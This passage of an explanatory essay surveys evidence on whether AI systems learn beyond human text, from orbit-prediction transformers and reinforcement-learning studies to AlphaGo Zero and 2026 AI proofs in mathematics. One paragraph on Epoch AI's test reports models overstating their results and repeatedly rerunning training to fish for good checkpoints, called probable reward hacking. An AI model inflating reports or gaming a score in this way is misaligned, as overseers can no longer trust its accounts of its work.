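where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained the model a little further to predict this force, on the assumption that a system that already used the law would learn the task easily. It did badly. They also used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

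Part of this failure may have been unavoidable. The path of a small planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the positions reveal little about m₁, which the force formula requires. The comparison model received the masses directly. But the positions do reveal how a planet's acceleration changes with distance. A model that had found the law should at least have got that relationship right, and the formulas show no sign that this one did.

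Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. An untrained model treats the tokens for neighbouring intervals as unrelated, so it first has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the original model had learned only a rough map of space, which would have made it hard to calculate distances. They gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

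The new models predicted orbits better, but which law they learned depended on how much of the past they could see. With 100 earlier positions, a model worked out the shape of the ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler had done. With only two, it could not fit an ellipse so well and had to use something like Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

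The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. Liu and colleagues could read the force from this model's internals almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the model that saw 100 positions.

This reply shows that a transformer can represent Newton's law, so the architecture's limits did not cause the earlier failure. But it doesn't show that a model would find the law unaided. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations require two, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. They acknowledge that the network never outputs an equation. The model that fitted ellipses also made more accurate long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's. A law is valuable because it applies to new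 problems, such as the path of a cannonball or a comet, and the training data contained no such problems.

Human text differs from these data because a physics library discusses planets, pendulums, tides and falling stones together, which makes one law that covers them all more useful to a model. The orbit experiments are therefore good evidence that accurate prediction can occur without understanding, but only weak evidence about a model that has read widely. According to 张, Mullainathan himself regards an AI system's May 2026 refutation of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature.

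### What a small model's failure can show

Leaks of later knowledge, modern judges and helpful prompts all make a historical model look better than it should. Small size, misread scans and missing texts make it look worse, and any of these three could explain why GPT-1900 failed to find quantum mechanics. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used for a modern model. Almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from one set of library books, and only 0.13 per cent comes from a collection of scientific papers. Both TypewriterLM and talkie were trained mainly on English text, although much of the physics that led to relativity and quantum theory was published in German.

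For comparison, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but trained on text from today's web. The twin did better than talkie on standard tests, and leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Researchers could ask the twin to explain general relativity and derive simple consequences from it. If it couldn't do so after reading many explanations, a similar model's failure to invent the theory would be almost no evidence about whether old texts imply it.

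Larger historical models will help, but old text is limited. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Even if that model clearly failed to reach later discoveries, a text-only learner with today's resources might still reach them. A later cutoff, such as 2010, would allow much more training text and let researchers test the model on many recent discoveries. It would also make it harder to keep later information out of the training text, since web pages often change after publication.

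One success would be more informative than many failures, provided that no leak or hint could explain it. The model should learn only from text dated before the cutoff, with no modern judge in its later training, and its prompt should broadly describe the physics of the time without revealing the decisive anomaly. The model would have to produce a theory with numerical consequences. General relativity, for example, accounts for the roughly 43 arcseconds a century of drift in Mercury's perihelion that Newtonian gravity left unexplained, and a lucky phrase about curved space would not yield that number. Researchers should report every attempt, including failures, and the model should be able to give reasons for preferring the right theory to its other guesses.

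Experimenters should also ask the model for facts that nobody could have inferred at the time, such as the winner of a later election. If it answered many of these correctly, later text must have leaked into its training data. If it failed on such facts but found several later theories, and larger versions found them more often, that would be strong evidence that the old texts contained enough to reach those theories.

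## Training comparisons: what feedback from an environment adds to learning from people

Researchers use historical models to test how far a model can get by reading alone. They test what acting adds by taking a model that has learned from people, training it further on the outcomes of its own attempts, and comparing it with the original. The board game Go allows a cleaner comparison because one program was trained on human games and another was trained without them.

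### Learning from checked attempts

The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check. The model writes several answers to a problem, which differ because it chooses tokens at random according to its probabilities. A program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The adjusted model repeats the process on the next problems.

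Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The average score is 2/8, or 0.25, so the differences from the average are

correct answer: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

wrong answer: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the two correct answers more probable, in proportion to 0.75, and those in the six wrong answers less probable, in proportion to 0.25. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version, also divides both numbers by the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.43, giving +1.73 and −0.58. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its difference from the average would have been 0.875, so training reinforces rarer successes more strongly.

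Because the check covers only the result, training also reinforces any useless detours in a correct answer. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) explains that training can reinforce correct reasoning only if the model produces some. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt will get at least one of eight right only about 8 per cent of the time. In this simple form, reinforcement learning therefore has to start from things the model already does occasionally, which a newly pretrained model learned from people.

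### Where the feedback comes from

When people rate a model's answers, their opinions about which answer is better are also testimony. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this "human prejudgement", because the rater judges an answer without seeing what would happen if someone acted on it. They argue that a model trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters underrate. They treat a person's report of a result differently. If someone bakes a cake from the model's recipe and says it was dry, their report is still testimony, but it contains a new observation.

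A proof checker tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, and a program's tests show whether its outputs are right. Both reveal logical consequences of things already written down. A reasoner with unlimited time could work these out without help, so such feedback can take a model beyond the explicit record but not beyond what the record supports. In practice, these checks are often mixed with experiment or testimony. A test that times a program on a real chip is a small experiment. For many mathematics problems, the checking program only compares the model's final answer with an answer key. The key is testimony, so the model may find a new route to the answer, but somebody already had the answer.

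Only experiments and other new observations can reveal facts that can't be worked out from what people have already recorded. If a medicine damages the heart after ten years and nothing known so far hints at it, no rater or proof checker could reveal the damage to a model, but scans of patients' hearts could. Silver and Sutton suggest rewards based on measurements such as resting heart rate, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. They also suggest using a simulator to measure the strength of new materials. A simulator is closer to a proof checker, because it computes the consequences of the physics its programmers gave it. If that physics is wrong about a new alloy, the model will learn the mistake.

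### Go with and without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that was given the rules of Go but no human games. It began by playing at random against itself. Before each move, it explored possible continuations in 1,600 simulations, guided by a neural network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. This search usually found better moves than the network suggested alone. The network was then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made later searches stronger.

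For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in human games from an online server, then tested both networks on professional games. The human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of the professionals' moves. The self-taught one predicted 49.0 per cent after three days of training, and a larger version reached 51.3 per cent after 40 days. But the self-taught player was much stronger, and beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. Predicting a good player's move and finding a winning one turned out to be different skills, as Sutton's distinction between predicting people and predicting the world would suggest.

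In Silver and colleagues' table, the self-taught network predicted the winners of professional games more accurately than the human-trained network, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207, although they write the opposite in the text. If the table is right, playing against itself taught AlphaGo Zero more about who was winning than training on human games would have, even in games between people, but left it worse at predicting their moves.

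The comparison is imperfect because the human games came from amateurs, according to the same paper's tables, and the network trained on them might have played better if it had learned from stronger players. AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic algorithm but also human data, had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, so human data had not given Master a lasting advantage. AlphaGo Zero's strength also depended heavily on looking ahead during the game. Its rating was 5,185 with this search and 3,055 when it simply played the move its network rated highest. A gap of only 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.

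During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. DeepMind (2017) announced that the system was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is a fair claim about human knowledge of how to play well, but people also knew the rules of Go, which determine the best move in every position. AlphaGo Zero therefore went far beyond what people had recorded about good play, but its discoveries were still implied by the rules. It also had a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner at the end of each game, which most sciences lack.

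The original AlphaGo, known for its surprising move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, learned both from people and from feedback. It was first trained on human moves, and reinforcement learning then adjusted it towards winning games "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy" (Silver, 2016). Language models are trained in a similar sequence, but with a much larger share of human material.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities to language models?

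Many researchers assumed that language models would also discover new strategies through reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

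pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of single attempts (pass@1) has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). A trained model might therefore look far better on a single attempt, even though its base model could already find the same answers.

Yue and colleagues compared openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved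 within 256 attempts fell. Given enough attempts, the base models could solve almost every problem that the trained models could.

With so many attempts, a base model might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, they found at least one sound solution by the base model for 24 of 25 such questions. They also tested a model that other developers had trained on written reasoning from a stronger model, a method called distillation. Unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning, it did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so imitating the stronger model had added new abilities.

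The result is important, but pass@k is a generous measure of what a model can do. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, given enough attempts. A model that gives one right answer among 255 wrong ones usually can't identify the right one, so the checker has to supply that information. Reinforcement learning makes the right answer common, which may turn a lucky guess into something closer to knowledge, even if the model could already produce every step.

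*ProRL*, a 2025 paper from the chip company NVIDIA, reached a more optimistic conclusion after training models for longer. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, quotes its claim that trained models solved problems where base models failed "regardless of the number of attempts". Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that the paper's graphs stop at 256 attempts. He then imagines a problem that needs 20 correct steps in a row. If the base model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time, its chance of solving the whole problem is

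0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the chance becomes

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

Seeing the base model succeed would take more attempts than anyone could run, yet the trained model may not have learned any new steps. Byrnes concludes that such a gain would not count as a genuinely new solution. For long problems, though, the difference between a new ability and a more reliable old one matters less in practice, since a mathematician who got nine steps in ten wrong could not prove much.

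### Gains hidden by losses

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why pass@256 might fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, the best estimate of its success rate is 1/8, and at that rate it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's probability on the kinds of answer it already gives most often. The model may then stop producing the unusual answers that other problems need.

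Chen and colleagues looked for new abilities directly by tracking problems that a seven-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary reinforcement learning, some of these became solvable, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The researchers then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The model could learn from these failures because the training rule gave each wrong answer a score of −1 without comparing it with the other attempts. This made the wrong answers it had tried less likely and left more probability for other answers.

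They turned this into a method that concentrates training on unsolved problems. Two of their four tests were MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students.

| | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
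| After the new method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so an improvement of ten percentage points means three more problems solved. On the other two tests, the new method's pass@256 was equal to the base model's or 0.2 points higher. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a problem is beyond a model. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time. The study supports the narrower claim that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains, and it gives some evidence of such gains in small models.

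Other papers are more sceptical. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a different way to protect rare correct answers, but most of the method's advantage came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could already solve. For new problems, the paper recommends other methods, such as search, tools or learning from a stronger model. A survey, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached".

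Feedback from an environment might add more when a model can use tools, because a model that can search gets new information partway through an attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it may first have to look up who the director is. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained one copy of a model to imitate expert searches and another by reinforcement learning on the same 200 problems. They gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions that needed two linked searches. The original model solved 77, the imitation-trained copy 73 and the copy trained by reinforcement learning 81.

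After reinforcement learning, the model solved five problems it had previously missed and missed one it had previously solved, a difference that chance could easily produce. On 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three. The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine linked questions that the imitator missed, while the imitator solved one that the other model missed. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better use of the retrieved information, since the searches changed less. All of that information came from paragraphs people had written, so the model had become better at using what people had already recorded.

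### New combinations of old skills

Experiments give better evidence of new abilities when researchers control what a model already knows. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models functions such as f and g but held back the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination and use what they had learned in new settings. The task resembles Abreu and colleagues' test of two-step facts, in which ordinary training taught a model the separate facts but left it poor at combining them.

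A model seems to need the separate skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them in new ways. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations when a model had already learned the individual skills. When the model had instead memorised finished combinations, reinforcement learning only made its existing answers more likely, and the version from before reinforcement learning matched its performance within 32 attempts.

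Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 7 can reach 26 with 3 × 7 + 5. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and with arrangements of operations they had not seen. They learned some arrangements much later than others and remained unreliable on a few.

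Some results are negative. Reinforcement learning in *OMEGA* (2025) greatly improved models' performance on separate mathematical skills but often failed to help them combine those skills. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) suggests that reward design may explain some of these failures. Its training first rewards partial progress on programming puzzles and only later requires a fully correct program, so a model can learn before it first solves a puzzle.

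Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs by the standards of leading laboratories, so they are weak evidence of what larger models and longer runs can achieve. They do suggest how reinforcement learning could exceed the explicit record. A model learns the parts from people, combines them in ways nobody wrote down, and keeps the combinations that pass a check.

### How much do models still owe to people?

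Silver and Sutton expect experience to overtake human data as the main source of progress in AI. They argue that high-quality human data is running out and that it cannot contain new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It produced 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

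They also imagine that an AI system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing their ideas against the world, so a system that can't do this would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

This argument works better for experiments than for mathematics, since a new theorem follows from axioms already written down. Not every advance in physics begins with new observations either, as Einstein's work on general relativity shows. But Silver and Sutton are right that somebody had to test his theory, because books on Newtonian physics could not have confirmed it.

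Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered simulations but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. They think agents that can use computers and laboratory instruments will do so. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that AI systems still struggled to learn from experience on a test based on a complex board game.

Byrnes argues that today's language models still owe most of their abilities to imitation. One of his arguments is that a model learns something from every token in pretraining, whereas a pass-or-fail check in reinforcement learning provides at most one bit of information about a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. He estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half the computing power in training, it might contribute only 0.01 per cent of the information.

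Readers objected that some information matters much more than the rest. A small change to how a model reasons could be worth more than a million of the facts it learns in pretraining, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. Another reader asked why companies would spend perhaps a fifth of their computing power on reinforcement learning if it is so inefficient. Byrnes replied that it makes a small change that companies value highly and can't get more cheaply, unless they have a better model to copy. He also changed a heading in his essay to refer to information content instead of capabilities.

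Byrnes offers another calculation based on how much each stage improves the odds of completing a task. Suppose that pretraining raises the chance of success from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90 per cent. Measured in doublings, the two improvements are

log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322

log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10

By this measure, pretraining accounts for almost all of the improvement, but the measure is biased toward whichever training stage comes first. An untrained model produces random tokens, so just learning to write grammatical sentences would account for a large part of the 322 doublings, even though grammar does not explain most of a model's ability to prove theorems.

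Byrnes's comparison with game-playing programs is more persuasive. Self-play took a program past centuries of accumulated Go knowledge in three days, starting from nothing. He argues that reinforcement learning has done nothing like this for language models. When a model finds a new mathematical result, mathematicians can usually understand it with concepts they already have or can learn from human textbooks. He thinks models do best where they have both plenty of human examples and automatic checks, as in debugging software. He considers it still unknown whether automatic checks would be enough in a field far from anything people have thought about.

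Byrnes is describing the models of 2026, while Silver and Sutton are mostly predicting what will come after them, so both views could be right. Even if nearly all of a model's abilities come from people, a small addition from experience could allow it to discover something new.

### Inventing a training method

An AI system that has read widely and can run its own experiments should be in a good position to make discoveries. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this in October 2026 by asking two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

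The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Neither was trained on text alone. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* reports, for example, that GPT-5.6 learned from web text, material from human trainers, and reinforcement learning on successful answers. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that run AI training, but no internet access.

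On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the terms of the task, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent. The remaining gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that a useless method would look good by chance. Feedback from an experiment is useful only if the learner accounts for this kind of luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, or scoring well by a route the designers did not intend.

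Newer models had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it too but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original result despite knowing the idea, so putting ideas into practice must also have been difficult for them.

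This was a single, demanding task. The human method was a published success, and a human researcher starting from the same baseline with the same budget might well have found nothing. Still, another test had a similar outcome. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing power and the central questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues blamed, among other things, poor judgement about what was worth publishing, failure to abandon unpromising approaches, and unimaginative responses when a research design proved flawed.

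## Case reports: new results from AI systems and what kind of learning produced them

In 2026, AI systems had far more success in mathematics than in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method. They proved theorems that no person had proved and showed that several widely used assumptions were false. Mathematicians had looked for some of these results for decades. The results were missing from the explicit record, though they could be derived from it.

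### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. A rescaled grid does better. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1² + 8² and 4² + 7²), so a point in a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of √65, those distances become 1, and there are about 8n pairs. The best grids of this kind give

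n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent creeps down towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

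The number of ways to write 65 as a sum of two squares depends on how it factors in the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems with richer symmetries, and used known theorems to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these theorems well, but were surprised that the theorems applied to points in a plane.

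OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or given software for searching through proof strategies. Staff gave it a collection of Erdős's problems, and outside mathematicians checked its proof and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning but did not describe its training.

Mathematicians disagree about how new the ideas in the proof were. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics work, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". But the number theorist Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Several experts OpenAI consulted said that proving Erdős right would have been richer than finding a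 counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that apply elsewhere.

Sendhil Mullainathan's view is that the result introduced new abstractions while drawing on existing ideas. That seems about right if "new" means new to geometry. For 80 years, geometers had built on the Gaussian integers without seeing that another number system in the same family would work better. Treating a familiar tool as one case of something more general is a kind of abstraction, even though number theorists already had the general theory. The discovery resembles Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, except that the model also had to complete a long, difficult construction. Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to the companion paper, thinks AI systems have an advantage in this kind of work because they can pursue a complicated approach for longer than a mathematician can without being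 overwhelmed.

### A hypothesis that many papers relied on

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A or B or not C". Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers assumed this hypothesis when proving that many other problems are hard too.

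In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm's running time is, apart from a much smaller factor,

2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. But the fraction shrinks very slowly: with base-2 logarithms, it is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility for inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the discovery changes what people know about the limits of computation but doesn't help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem faster.

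Anthropic also presented a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The company states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Staff then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. A label on the paper gives the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

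Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, points out in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that someone may still translate the theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the computer verifies the wrong theorem. Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it expresses the intended result correctly, with a slightly weaker bound. Human researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

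A predictor that repeated the literature's usual assumption would have been wrong about this hypothesis. The models' proofs are stronger evidence than any number of papers that assume otherwise, because anyone can check them. Two companies' models reached the result at about the same time, which suggests that the ideas needed for it were already in the literature. But the companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so the timing is weak evidence about which kind of training was responsible.

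Earlier that month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two other standard assumptions. They concerned the time needed to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero (3SUM) and to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network (APSP). The paper lowers the exponents in the running times from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the first improvement saves less than 2 per cent of the work, ignoring constant factors. Virginia Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Josh Alman then simplified and strengthened.

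These successes come from a much larger number of attempts. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems, including many in computer science. Lance Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received, which implies that it tried more than 3,700. None of the results brought anyone closer to settling whether P equals NP, the central question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he still believes this question needs techniques AI won't invent by itself, but he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

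### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x. A standard formula, Li(x), estimates this number, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error stays small:

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ constant × √x × log x

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper to explain it. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and confirmed that every step is valid.

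People contributed more here than they did to Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he was combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related statement about functions. Stepanov's method uses multiplicity, which roughly means counting the same zero of a function several times, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of standard transformations, about √X of them for a sum with X terms. Alpöge expected this one suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

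It is still unclear what kind of success the proof is. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize such problems partly because solving one should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge describes some of the ideas in the simplified problem as new, which would make this proof more likely than the Erdős result to contain new abstractions. But Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

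The proof also drew on a less important result from another AI system. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz describes it, runs from OpenAI's release of that result on 6 October to 16 November, just under six weeks. Researchers who want to know what a model can learn from people alone will therefore have to remove AI-generated mathematics from its training text and from anything it can look up.

### Proteins and the laboratory

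Unlike a mathematical proof, a new protein can't be checked in Lean. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Protein designers often want a protein that binds, or sticks, to a chosen target molecule. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News (2026), summarising a report in *Nature*, said that about 11 per cent of the designs bound.

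A protein assembled from amino acids at random would almost never bind to a chosen target, so a success rate of one in nine shows that the designs contained a good deal of knowledge. Some of it came from specialised biology models, which helped supply sequences and choose candidates. These models typically learn from large databases of measured proteins, which are quite different from ordinary testimony.

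The laboratory supplied the knowledge of which designs worked. Before the tests, someone who trusted the method could at most have expected a minority of the designs to bind. If each had an independent 11 per cent chance, a laboratory that tested 20 of them would find at least one success with a probability of

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90

A useful protein could therefore come out of a process in which the model was usually wrong. Experiments are needed because nobody can calculate reliably enough whether a protein binds, although one could argue that the record already implied the answer, since the laws of physics presumably determine it. The finding that a particular design binds is the clearest of these cases of exceeding what the record supports, and credit for it belongs to both the model and the laboratory. Further experiments would be needed to show that the protein is safe or effective as a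 medicine.

A model can get closer to a discovery by analysing existing measurements. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that researchers used thousands of AI agents to analyse existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents connected the effects of disrupting particular genes with the scientific literature and identified possible biological mechanisms. If these links are new, they go beyond what people had already written down, but scientists still have to test whether the mechanisms are real.

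### Forecasts

Contestants in forecasting contests predict events that haven't happened yet, so they can't find the answers in any text. The forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won.

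*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a better idea of how AI systems compare with the best human forecasters. It compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

The bots outperformed individual human forecasters by winning the cup. Their forecasts were better calibrated or better informed than those of the people they beat, but a forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance doesn't know that it will happen. The tie with the professionals suggests that the bots used the available information about as well as a strong human team. Forecasting bots usually search recent news, which gives them testimony that wasn't in their training text, and their developers may also have trained them on how earlier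 questions turned out. The results therefore can't show what a text-only model would have predicted.

People and machines can also fail to predict the same event. Williams reports that expert forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that by the end of the year someone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. In a forecast Mowshowitz describes, Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent. One failed forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster's general accuracy, but Claude had also called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

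### Separating the causes of a discovery

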